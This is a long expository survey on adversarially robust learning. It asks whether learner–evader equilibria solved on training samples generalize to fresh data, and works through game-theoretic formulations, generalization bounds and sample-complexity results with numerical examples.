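# Do learner–adversary equilibria computed on training samples generalize to the data distribution?

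## The game on the training sample and the game on fresh data

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or photographs by what they show. Some people alter inputs to fool a classifier. Spammers rewrite a message until the filter lets it through, and malware authors rework a file until the scanner passes it. Researchers call this evasion and have studied it for more than two decades (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*). It drew wide attention after 2013, when work on image recognition showed that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. Jailbreak prompts for large language models are a recent form of the same problem.

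A common defence treats evasion as a game in which one player chooses a classifier and the other alters each example to defeat it. The designer deploys the classifier that performs best against these alterations. The designer can solve this game only on a training sample, but real evaders later attack the deployed classifier with messages and files outside that sample. The solution is therefore useful only if it generalizes, meaning that its performance on the sample predicts its performance on new data from the same source.

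### The players and what they play for

The learner chooses a classifier h from a fixed class H, such as all neural networks of a given design or all cut-offs on a single score. The evader alters inputs so that h misclassifies them. The perturbation set U(x) contains every altered version that the evader could submit in place of an input x. For images, a standard choice allows each pixel to change by at most some small amount. For malware, U(x) might contain every version of a file that still runs and still does its damage. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) place only one requirement on U(x), that it is never empty. They also stress that the training examples are uncorrupted, and an opponent who corrupts the training set poses a different problem.

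The robust loss of h on an example (x, y), where y is the correct label, is 1 if h misclassifies any input in U(x), and 0 otherwise. For example, a spam filter that catches a message and 999 rewordings of it, but misses another that the evader could have sent, has the same robust loss on that message as a filter that misses them all. If the evader can change nothing, U(x) contains only x and the robust loss is the ordinary error.

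The game on the training sample uses the robust training error, which is the average robust loss over that sample. The game on fresh data uses the robust test error, which is the expected robust loss over the distribution D that produces the data. Engineers estimate the robust test error on examples held back from training.

| | Empirical game | Population game |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in play | the n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) | every example that D can produce |
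| Learner's strategy | a classifier h from H | a classifier h from H |
| Evader's strategy | a list of n altered inputs, with zᵢ taken from U(xᵢ) | a rule that picks an altered input from U(x) for every possible example (x, y) |
| Payoff, which the learner lowers and the evader raises | share of the n altered inputs that h gets wrong | probability that h gets a fresh altered input wrong |
| Payoff when the evader plays best against h | robust training error | robust test error |
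| Can the learner compute it? | in principle, yes | no, because D is unknown |

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, make the parallel between the two games explicit by writing a single objective that can take either the true distribution or the empirical one. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, describe the evader in the population game as shifting the whole data distribution within set limits. They prove that, against a fixed classifier, this evader can cause exactly as much error as one who attacks each point separately.

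The learner wants a good result in the population game but can only work on the empirical one. Montasser and colleagues write that most research had focused on computing the empirical solution, even though the true objective was always the population risk.

### Moving together and moving first

Both games are zero-sum, since whatever error the evader adds is the learner's loss. Write f(h, z) for the payoff when the learner plays h and the evader plays z. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, set out two notions of a solution to such a game. A pair (h\*, z\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player gains by changing strategy alone:

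f(h\*, z) ≤ f(h\*, z\*) ≤ f(h, z\*), for every h and every z.

This suits players who move at the same time. If the learner has to commit first, and the evader sees the classifier before responding, the right notion is a Stackelberg equilibrium:

f(h\*, z) ≤ f(h\*, z\*) ≤ max over z′ of f(h, z′), for every h and every z.

Only the last term differs between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria. When a learner at a Nash equilibrium considers switching to another classifier, it treats the evader's altered inputs as fixed. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, it expects the evader to respond to the new classifier with a new attack. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) describes how to find a Stackelberg solution by working backwards, first finding the evader's best response to each classifier and then choosing the classifier that performs best given that response.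 To do this, the learner must know the evader's goal. In a zero-sum game, that goal is to maximize the learner's error, but real evaders may have other goals.

Every Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game also satisfies the Stackelberg condition, because f(h, z\*) can't exceed the maximum over z′, but a Stackelberg solution need not be a Nash equilibrium. Jin and colleagues give the payoff sin(x + y), where one player chooses x to minimize it and the other chooses y to maximize it. Whichever player moves second can always bring the payoff to the value they prefer, −1 or 1, so no pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg solution still exists whenever the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are compact (closed and bounded, for lists of numbers). *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) models adversarial deep learning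 as a Stackelberg game and proves that an equilibrium exists. Meunier and colleagues show that approximate Nash equilibria exist if both players may randomize.

In the empirical game, the learner's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium is the classifier in H with the lowest robust training error. Learning theorists call the rule that selects it robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). Finding this classifier exactly is generally infeasible for neural networks, so engineers use adversarial training instead, which Hanneke and Shaeiri treat as the practical counterpart of RERM.

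*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that became standard. For each batch of training images, the algorithm attacks every image with projected gradient descent. It repeatedly nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. It then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The moves follow the Stackelberg order, since the algorithm computes each attack against the current network and each update takes the attack into account.

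Adversarial training only approximates the game on the training sample. The attack is a local search and could miss the worst alteration in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset, and found that the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers. This is decent evidence that better attacks of the same kind are rare, though they concede that isolated worse points might exist. The weight updates are also a local search, and the network trains on a smooth loss that stands in for the 0-or-1 robust loss.

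All of these are errors in solving the empirical game. A perfect solver would remove them but not the difference between the sample and the distribution. Mądry and colleagues wrote their objective as an average over the distribution, but training uses a finite dataset. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), on large language models, criticizes researchers for concentrating on better attacks while current methods leave the gap between empirical and population robust risk unaddressed. That seems too sweeping for image classifiers, where the gap has its own literature, but the paper is right that most of the effort has gone into better attacks.

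### Costs that nobody can compute

Papers often move from the distribution to the sample without comment. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) makes this step explicit and explains why it was necessary.

Their running example is a spam filter. The learner chooses the weights w of a linear classifier. The opponent, whom they call the data generator, represents all email senders, honest and abusive. Messages follow a distribution p at training time. The data generator transforms p into ṗ, the distribution of messages once the filter is in use. The learner's true cost is the filter's weighted loss averaged over ṗ. The data generator's true cost is a different loss averaged over ṗ, plus a penalty for moving ṗ away from p, since a spam message that no longer advertises anything is useless to the spammer. This game is more general than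 the zero-sum one above because the two costs need not be exact opposites. A fraudster, for example, wants to make a profit, which is different from wanting the filter to make as many mistakes as possible.

Both costs depend on ṗ, and nobody knows ṗ when the filter is under construction. Brückner and colleagues concluded that the players cannot calculate their costs for any practical purpose. In place of p they put the training sample, and in place of ṗ they put a transformed training sample Ḋ, in which an altered message ẋᵢ replaces each xᵢ. The learner's cost then becomes something a computer can evaluate for any given pair of moves:

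Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(f(ẋᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ · Ω(w)

Here f(ẋᵢ) is the filter's score for the altered message, ℓ is the loss, cᵢ is the weight of that message, and Ω(w) is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the filter's weights from fitting the sample too closely. The number ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

They then warned that the transformed sample "must not be mistaken for test data", because test data are generated under ṗ after both players have committed. The formula includes the penalty Ω(w) for this reason.

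With the costs in this form, Brückner and colleagues could prove that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if the losses are convex, the two players' losses have matching curvature, and the two regularizers together are strong enough. Uniqueness matters because, if there are several equilibria and each player picks a different one, the combination can be arbitrarily bad for both. The condition on the regularizers can be interpreted to mean that the more the data may change between training and use, the more heavily the learner has to regularize. The theorem concerns only the empirical costs, however, and does not bound the learner's cost under ṗ. To assess that cost, the researchers relied on experiments with real email.

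Their set-up represents the data generator's strategy in the empirical game as a single vector, made of the n altered training messages laid end to end. The vector therefore has an entry for each training message but none for a message written later. The spammer who writes a later message would not use the vector anyway. The filter is fixed by then, so the spammer looks for the best alteration of the new message against it, which is a separate optimization that the computed equilibrium did not include.

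### A detector with a single threshold

This can go wrong even when a malware detector gives each file a single score. Suppose half of all files are malware, and scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4 for benign files and between 0.6 and 1 for malware. The learner chooses a threshold and flags every file that scores at or above it. The evader can lower a malware file's score by up to 0.15 but cannot change the scores of benign files.

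Now suppose that the lowest malware score in the training sample is 0.70, and the learner chooses the threshold 0.55. The evader can lower that score only to 0.55, and the detector still flags the file, so the robust training error is zero. The ordinary test error is also zero, because without evasion no benign file reaches 0.55 and no malware scores below 0.6.

On fresh data with evasion, however, any malware file that starts below 0.70 can move below 0.55. These files range from 0.60 to 0.70, which is a quarter of the malware range, and malware is half of all files, so the robust test error is 12.5%. An ordinary test on unaltered files would not have detected this error.

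In the empirical game, the threshold 0.55 is part of an equilibrium under both the Nash and Stackelberg definitions. The learner's error is already zero, and no alteration of the training files can raise it. In the population game, 0.55 is not part of any equilibrium. If the evader exploits the weak stretch, the learner does better by moving to 0.43, where the error is zero because altered malware never scores below 0.45 and benign files never score above 0.40. If the evader doesn't exploit the weak stretch, it can do better by doing so. Researchers often accept an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a stated small amount by changing strategy alone. For 0.55 to qualify here, that amount would have to be at least 6.25 percentage points, half of the 12.5.

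The threshold 0.43 is also an equilibrium strategy in the empirical game, as is every threshold above the highest benign score in the sample, up to and including 0.55. All of these thresholds have the same payoff on the sample, so the learner needs a criterion from outside the game to choose among them. A learner who dislikes false alarms would choose 0.55. The highest benign training score is just under 0.40, so a learner who leaves equal room on both sides would choose about 0.475 and have a robust test error of about 3%. For a spam filter, a regularizer can guide this kind of choice, which helps but doesn't remove the problem.

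### Measuring the difference

Two easily confused numbers measure how far a classifier falls short on fresh data. The robust generalization gap is the robust test error minus the robust training error, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) also defines it. The excess robust error is the robust test error minus the lowest robust test error of any classifier in H. For the threshold 0.55, both are 12.5 points, because the best threshold has no error.

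The gap and the excess can differ when the evader is stronger. If it can lower scores by 0.25 instead of 0.15, altered malware can reach 0.35, among the benign files, and even the best threshold has a robust test error of 6.25%. A learner with the same sample could choose a threshold of 0.45, which again has zero robust training error and 12.5% robust test error. The gap is then 12.5 points, but the excess is only 6.25 because no threshold could have avoided the rest. A useless detector can also have a small gap. One that never flags anything is wrong on about half the files in the sample and half of fresh files, so its gap is close to zero but its excess is very large. Results about one quantity therefore don't settle the other, and some of the disagreement in later sections arises because people are measuring different quantities.

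Montasser and colleagues define sample complexity as the smallest number of training examples with which some learning rule, whatever the data distribution, comes within ε of the best robust error in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. For the single threshold on this distribution, with the evader back at 0.15, a learner who always chooses the top of the permitted range needs few examples. The unlucky sample above, with no malware below 0.70, has probability 0.75 to the power n when there are n malware examples, which is about 6% for ten examples and about 0.02% for thirty. To keep the robust test error to 1% with 95% confidence, 149 malware examples are enough.

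Whether that carries over to richer classes depends on their capacity, usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can flag or pass any single score but can't flag the lower of two scores while passing the higher. Without an evader, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. With an evader, there is a second capacity to consider, which measures the patterns of robust losses the class can produce. Montasser and colleagues proved that this second capacity can be arbitrarily larger than d, even when d is 1. How much this gap matters is one of the main points of dispute.

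### Four answers

Researchers have answered the question of whether the training equilibrium generalizes in four main ways.

- Enough data suffices: on a large sample the robust training error is close to the robust test error for every classifier in the class at once, so whichever one the learner picks will do about as well against fresh attacks.
- Robustness needs far more data than accuracy: in a construction by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), which Montasser and colleagues summarize, a fixed number of examples is enough for accuracy in any number of dimensions, while the number needed for robustness grows at nearly the square root of the dimension or faster.
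- A mixture of classifiers succeeds where a single one fails: for some classes no rule that must return one classifier from the class can guarantee low robust error however much data it has, and a vote among several of them can.
- The training procedure causes the gap: as adversarial training of a neural network continues, the robust training error can keep falling while the robust test error rises, so at least part of the blame lies with how engineers train the network.

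## The case that enough data makes the training equilibrium hold

The classical statistical argument is that if a large sample estimates every payoff accurately, a solution computed from the estimates can't be far from a solution of the true game. An accurate estimate for one classifier isn't enough, because the learner searches through many and keeps the one that does best on the sample, which favours classifiers that did well there by chance. Learning theorists therefore require uniform convergence, which means that, with high probability, payoffs on the sample and on the distribution differ by at most some small e for all strategies at once.

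### From accurate payoffs to an approximate equilibrium

Suppose the evader's strategy a is a rule that turns any example, old or new, into an altered input. Write F(h, a) for the population payoff and Fₙ(h, a) for the average over the n training examples, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every pair (h, a). Let (h\*, a\*) be a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. Then, for any other classifier h,

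F(h\*, a\*) ≤ Fₙ(h\*, a\*) + e ≤ Fₙ(h, a\*) + e ≤ F(h, a\*) + 2e.

The outer steps use the closeness of the payoffs, and the middle step holds because h\* is the learner's best reply to a\* on the sample. The learner can therefore gain at most 2e by switching. The same reasoning limits the evader, for any other rule a:

F(h\*, a) ≤ Fₙ(h\*, a) + e ≤ Fₙ(h\*, a\*) + e ≤ F(h\*, a\*) + 2e.

So an exact equilibrium on the sample is a 2e-approximate equilibrium of the population game, and a g-approximate equilibrium on the sample is a (2e + g)-approximate one.

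Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove this for games with any number of players whose payoffs are available only as noisy output from a simulator, such as a model of an ad auction or energy market. They also show that the error bound still holds when players randomize, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of payoffs that are each off by at most e. Conversely, every equilibrium of the true game is a 2e-approximate equilibrium of the sampled one, so a list of all the sampled game's 2e-approximate equilibria includes every true equilibrium.

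In *Adversarial Generalized Method of Moments*, Lewis and Syrgkanis (2018) obtained a similar result for a game in econometrics. A modeller proposes a causal model, and an adversary picks test functions that expose where the model's errors fail to average out to zero. The two players adjust their strategies over T rounds on a finite sample. Their strategies, averaged over the rounds, form an approximate equilibrium of the population game. The approximation error has an optimization part, which shrinks like 1/√T, and a statistical part, which depends on the sample size and the richness of the two players' options but not on T. The proof needs a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, and Lewis and Syrgkanis acknowledge that the deep networks in their experiments don't satisfy this.

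They also had to restrict the adversary to a finite set of test functions. Without this restriction, the adversary could choose a function that is non-zero at only one point, where the sample might contain no data.

Evasion has the same problem, but worse. An evasion rule can attack the n training messages and leave every other message alone. If the filter is vulnerable on those messages, the rule does very well on the sample and achieves nothing on new mail, however large n is. Its payoffs in the two games therefore differ greatly, so uniform convergence over all pairs fails. The theorem would hold if the evader were limited to a short list of rules, but a real spammer has no reason to keep to the list.

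### An evader who attacks each new example afresh

Estimating the robust loss, rather than the payoff of each attack rule, avoids this problem. For a fixed classifier, the robust loss on an example is 1 if the evader's best reply causes an error and 0 otherwise. The losses on the n training examples are independent, and the expected value of each is the robust test error.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded numbers, then applies. The probability that a fixed classifier's robust error on n training samples differs from its robust test error by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set, so an evader with a billion possible rewordings raises a given classifier's robust error without making it harder to estimate.

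Now take 1,000 candidate malware detectors, all chosen before anyone looks at the sample, and 10,000 training examples. To cover all the detectors at once, add up their 1,000 probabilities of failure and require the total to be at most 5%:

e = √( ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000) ) ≈ 0.023.

With 95% confidence, then, every detector's robust training error is within 2.3 percentage points of its robust test error. Let ĥ be the detector that wins on the sample and h° the one that is truly best. Writing R for robust test error and Rₙ for robust training error,

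R(ĥ) ≤ Rₙ(ĥ) + e ≤ Rₙ(h°) + e ≤ R(h°) + 2e,

so the winner's excess robust error is at most 4.6 points. This is a Stackelberg guarantee, since it already allows for an evader who finds the best alteration of each new file against ĥ.

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidate detectors because it depends on that number only through its logarithm. With 10,000 examples, the margin would be 1.4 points for a single detector and 3.0 for a million. Adding data has a larger effect. For 1,000 detectors, increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million reduces the margin to 0.23 points.

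I think the most useful application is to held-out data. An engineer can train 1,000 neural networks in any way, then compare them on 10,000 examples that played no part in training. Because the networks are fixed before the comparison, the 2.3-point margin holds regardless of how complicated they are. The calculation assumes the engineer can compute the robust loss exactly. If the engineer instead uses a search that sometimes misses the worst alteration, the margin applies to the error under that search, which may be lower than the error a better evader could cause.

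### Infinite classes and the price of an evader

Training a network means searching an infinite class, where the logarithm of the number of candidates is infinite. Most of these candidates barely differ from one another, however, and Rademacher complexity takes this into account by measuring how well a class can fit pure noise. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each training example zᵢ. For a class G of functions, find the one whose values line up best with the signs, and average the result over all draws of the signs:

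ℜ(G) = E[ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

A class with one function scores 0, and a class of 0-or-1 losses that can produce every pattern on the sample scores 1/2, the maximum for such losses.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply this to the game. Since the robust loss is still one bounded number per example, the ordinary theorem carries over at once. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

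robust test error ≤ robust training error + 2ℜ(robust losses) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The bound is useful mainly for large classes. At 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, its last term alone is 4.1 points, more than the whole margin for the 1,000 detectors. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues made a similar comparison for their games and found that, at 90% confidence, a Rademacher bound can be tighter only once there are about 50 million payoffs to estimate.

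For linear classifiers, we can calculate closely enough how much an evader adds to ℜ. A linear classifier predicts the label y, which is +1 or −1, from the sign of the score w·x. If the evader can change each of the d coordinates of x by at most r, the best attack moves every coordinate by r in the harmful direction. This lowers y(w·x) by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the learner may use any w of Euclidean length up to W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, which happens when all the weights have equal absolute value.

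Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of the attacked scores exceeds the ordinary complexity by at most

r · W · √d / √n.

They also prove that the attacked complexity is at least as large as the ordinary one and at least a fixed fraction of this extra term, so the dependence on dimension does not come from a loose proof. The factor √d disappears if the learner limits ‖w‖₁ to W instead of limiting the Euclidean length, because the attack can then lower a score by at most rW in any dimension. For a limit on the general p-norm, (Σⱼ|wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the factor is d^(1−1/p), which is √d for the Euclidean length (p = 2) and 1 for ‖w‖₁ (p = 1). In experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they found that penalizing ‖w‖₁ could reduce the robust generalization gap, and that the gap grew with the dimension.

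The effect of the √d factor depends on the data. The ordinary complexity is roughly W times the typical length of an input, divided by √n. If that length stays fixed as the dimension grows, the evader's term eventually becomes much larger than the ordinary one. For raw images, the length also grows like √d, so the ratio of the evader's term to the ordinary one is about r divided by the typical pixel value. If the evader can change each pixel by 3% of the full range, and a typical pixel value is half of that range, the extra term is only about 6% of the ordinary one. The evader can also increase the complexity through W, since a classifier that loses r‖w‖₁ from every score may need larger weights to keep a clear margin. Still, I wouldn't use this theorem to explain a very large gap on images.

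For neural networks, the results are less complete. Earlier work bounded the ordinary complexity of networks with limited weights by a quantity that grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. Yin and colleagues show that with an evader, the complexity is at least proportional to r√(d/n) when the only limit is on how much the layers together can stretch an input. This lower bound implies that some network in the class may have a large gap, but not that training will select it.

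Their upper bound covers networks with one hidden layer and uses a computable surrogate loss that is never below the true robust loss. A low surrogate loss on the sample therefore gives a guarantee about true robust test error. As before, limiting the sum of absolute weights, here in the first layer, removes the explicit polynomial dependence on dimension but leaves a logarithmic one.

### Counting patterns of robust losses

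A different way to handle infinite classes is to count the patterns of losses they can produce. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, replace each classifier by a version with three outputs: +1 or −1 if it gives that answer on the whole perturbation set, and "always wrong" if the evader can obtain both answers. The adversarial VC dimension, D, is the largest number of labelled examples on which these versions can produce every possible pattern of right and wrong. RERM then comes within e of the best robust error in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of examples of at most

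C · ( D ln(D/e) + ln(1/δ) ) / e²,

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the class or the evader.

For the malware detector with a single threshold, D is 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. Raising the threshold can only add robust errors on malware and remove them on benign files, so each file changes status at most once. Two files can therefore show at most three of the four possible error patterns.

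Cullina and colleagues prove the corresponding result for all linear classifiers with an offset. In d dimensions, the ordinary VC dimension of these classifiers is d + 1, and D is also d + 1 when the evader can move each input within a bounded ball in any of the usual norms. An example survives the attack if it lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and this distance is a linear function of the suitably scaled parameters, so the attack does not make the classifiers better able to fit patterns. If the evader can move inputs without limit in some directions, D is smaller, because every classifier that relies on those directions is always wrong.

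This is consistent with the √d that the evader adds to Rademacher complexity, because the two results have different baselines. A VC bound for linear classifiers depends on the dimension with or without an evader. A Rademacher bound can avoid that dependence when the weights and inputs are small, but the evader brings it back. Yin and colleagues object that the unchanged VC dimension doesn't explain why robust generalization is hard in practice. That's a fair objection, but the result does show that the evader does little harm to generalization when a linear learner has many times more examples than dimensions.

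For other classes, one can limit the number of alterations instead. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, study an evader with at most k alterations of each input and a learner who may draw a classifier at random from a mixture. They solve the empirical game by repeated play:

- The evader keeps a set of weights on the k alterations of each training example.
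- In each round the learner picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
- The evader then raises the weights of the alterations that fooled it.

After 4n·ln(k)/e² rounds, a uniform draw from all the learner's classifiers and the evader's average weighting are both within e of optimal on the sample. With n = 10,000 examples, k = 1,000 alterations and e = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 110 million rounds, each with a new search for the best classifier.

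The mixture also holds up on new data. If d now stands for the VC dimension of the class, then a sample of order

( k ln(k) · d + ln(1/δ) ) / e²

is enough for every mixture, including the computed one, to have robust training and test errors within e of each other. Allowing mixtures costs nothing extra here. The worst case of an average loss is at most the average of the worst cases, and averaging functions doesn't raise Rademacher complexity. Earlier work by Feige, Mansour and Schapire had required a finite class and a sample that grew like 1/e⁴.

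The factor k ln(k) is larger than necessary. The n examples have at most nk altered versions in total, and a class of VC dimension d can label nk points in at most (enk/d)^d ways, where e is the base of natural logarithms. Each labelling fixes all n robust losses, so the logarithm of the number of loss patterns grows with k only like d·ln(k). For a spam filter facing 1,000 rewordings per message, this replaces a factor of about 6,900 with one of about 7. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) attributes a bound of this kind, roughly d·ln(k) divided by the target error, to a 2022 version of the work by Attias and colleagues.

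In a digital system k is always finite, though it may be enormous. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the evader can change each value by up to 8 of its 256 levels in either direction, there are up to 17^3,072 altered images. The natural logarithm of this number is about 8,700, so the improved bound requires thousands of times as much data as it would for a handful of alterations. For a large network, that requirement is finite but far larger than any existing dataset.

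### Where the guarantee stops being useful

Deep networks are the main difficulty because they often have more adjustable weights than training examples. The standard capacity bounds then exceed 100%, so they are true but uninformative. Yin and colleagues note that researchers had already observed this for ordinary training, and that bounds scaled by the classifier's margin match experimental results more closely.

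Ordinarily trained networks often generalize well even when the bound on their gap is empty, so an empty bound isn't evidence of a large gap. For robust training, though, there is direct evidence. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, Yin and colleagues report that adversarial training can reach about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 47% on attacked test images. Unless a stronger attack would have exposed many more errors on the training images, this 49-point gap shows that the gaps in the network's class are not uniformly small at that sample size. A defender of the classical view can reply that the sample was too small. The theory is consistent with that reply but doesn't specify how large a sample would be enough, so it offers little help in deciding whether to collect ten times more data or a thousand times more.

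D can also far exceed the ordinary VC dimension, which is a problem in principle. Cullina and colleagues show this with a construction in which inputs are points on a grid with whole-number coordinates and each classifier flags exactly one point. No classifier flags two points, so the VC dimension is 1. The evader can move each coordinate by at most 1.

In two dimensions, take the harmless examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The classifier that flags only (0, 1) makes a robust error on (−1, 1), because the evader can move that example to (0, 1), but not on (1, −1), which is too far away. Flagging only (1, 0) reverses the two results, flagging only (0, 0) gives an error on both examples, and flagging only (1, 1) gives an error on neither, so all four patterns occur. In m dimensions, m examples of the same form show all 2^m patterns.

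The evader in this example has k = 3^m alterations of each input, so ln(k) is about 1.1m. The capacity therefore grows in proportion to ln(k), and no argument that relies on uniform convergence can drop the logarithm in general. If the perturbation sets are infinite, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees uniform convergence.

Without an evader, this would settle whether a class is learnable, because in ordinary classification a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. But a class can be learnable against an evader even when uniform convergence fails. Montasser removes the ln(k) by taking a majority vote over classifiers trained on resampled data, and his bound depends only on the VC dimension, even when the perturbation sets are infinite. Some classes of VC dimension 1 can't be learned against an evader by any proper learner, meaning one that returns a single classifier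 from the class.

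## The case that robustness needs much more data than accuracy

A uniform-convergence bound gives a number of examples that is enough, but a better proof could lower that number, so the bound can't show that robustness needs more data than accuracy. Showing that requires finding data on which a learner can be accurate after few examples, and proving that no learner can be robust after equally few. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for data made up of two spherical clusters of points.

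### Two clouds of points

Every example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d coordinates. Positive examples scatter around a centre θ and negative ones around −θ:

x = yθ + σg,

where g consists of d independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the spread. The learner doesn't know θ. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate of θ has size 1, but Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow with the dimension, up to a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions the noise in a single coordinate can then swamp the signal, and only many coordinates together tell the clouds apart.

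One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner multiplies it by its label to get w = yx = θ + σg, then classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. The score y(w·x) of a new example is about d on average, with a spread of about σ²√d. If σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4), that spread is a small fraction of d and the score is almost always positive. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the ordinary error is then at most 1% with high probability, however large d is.

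Now let the evader change each coordinate by at most r. The best attack lowers the score by r‖w‖₁, as in the earlier calculation for linear classifiers. Before the attack, the score is normally distributed with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, and the classifier fails whenever the score is below r‖w‖₁. The robust error is therefore exactly

Φ( (r‖w‖₁ − w·θ) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Setting r = 0 gives the ordinary error.

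The formula shows why noise in w does much more harm under attack. The noise in different coordinates has different signs, so it mostly cancels in w·θ but not in ‖w‖₁. The evader can perturb every coordinate to which the learner gave weight, including those where the weight is pure noise.

Suppose that d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, σ = 6 and r = 0.5, so the evader can cover half the distance from a class centre to the midpoint between the clouds. A learner who knew θ would have practically no robust error. A learner who instead sets w to the average of n label-signed examples gets these typical results:

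| Training examples | Score of a training example | Score of a fresh example | Spread of fresh scores | Attack lowers the score by | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370,000 | 10,000 | 3,650 | 24,300 | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 12,600 | 92% |
| 9 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,340 | 9,000 | 22% |
| 16 | 32,500 | 10,000 | 1,080 | 7,300 | 0.6% |

The ordinary error is about 0.3% with one example and negligible with four, but the robust error doesn't fall below 50% until there are seven examples.

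The robust training error is zero in every row. Each training example is part of w, so its noise lines up with its own copy in w and raises its score by far more than the attack can lower it. The average therefore solves the empirical game exactly, even with a single example. The true centre θ also solves it, with the same payoff of zero. The malware detector's thresholds tied on the sample in the same way, but with 10,000 coordinates there is no obvious middle to choose. Since the best possible robust error is close to zero, the last column is both the robust generalization gap and the excess robust error.

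Robustness to a weak evader needs almost no extra data. If r is 0.025 instead of 0.5, training on one example gives a robust error of about 0.8%. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one example is enough for robustness whenever r is at most d^(−1/4)/4, which is 0.025 here, provided σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4). For r between that value and 1/4, the number of examples guaranteed to be enough for averaging to succeed grows like r²√d.

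### Why a better learner doesn't help

Averaging is only one way to learn, and a cleverer method might get by with less. The main theorem of Schmidt and colleagues closes off this hope. Let σ be a constant times d^(1/4), and draw the coordinates of θ at random from a standard normal distribution. Then any procedure that turns n examples into a classifier has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, practically a coin toss, if

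n ≤ c · r²√d / log d,

where c is a constant. Together with the result for averaging, this pins down the number of examples that robustness needs up to a logarithm. For fixed r it is about √d times the number for accuracy. The square root is about 55 for a small colour photograph with 3,072 values and 1,000 for an input with a million.

The proof looks at the problem from the position of someone who has seen the sample but not θ. Their best guess at θ is the average of the label-signed examples, shrunk towards zero:

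m = n/(σ² + n) × the average.

Given the training sample, fresh positive examples are distributed around m, and fresh negative examples have a distribution of the same shape around −m. If no coordinate of m has magnitude larger than r, the evader can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one, which centers both distributions at the origin. The altered inputs then carry no information about their labels, so any rule the learner uses is wrong half the time on average.

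The last step is to find when m fits within the evader's budget. Each coordinate of m is typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size, and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. So m fits as long as n is below roughly r²σ²/(2 ln d). Since σ² grows like √d, the theorem follows.

The evader computes m without looking at the classifier. It needs the training sample, or an estimate of θ as good as the one the sample gives, but it can prepare the attack before the learner has trained anything. The learner therefore gains nothing here if the evader has to move at the same time instead of second. Drawing a classifier at random doesn't help either, and nor does a majority vote, which is just another rule from inputs to labels. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to the familiar observation that an altered image made to fool one neural network often fools another. The evader also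 uses the same shift for every example of a class, so, as they point out, it could get the same effect without touching individual inputs by moving the class centres by that amount before anyone draws the test data.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension, and its constants are loose. For the numbers in the table, the explicit version of the bound only rules out learning from fewer than 0.12 examples, which is no restriction. The table therefore shows how averaging fails, but only the theorem covers other methods, which also fail when the dimension is high enough and σ grows with it. Distribution-free guarantees such as Montasser's don't conflict with this, because the number of examples they require grows with the VC dimension, which for linear classifiers is about d, well above √d.

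### Data on which the extra cost disappears

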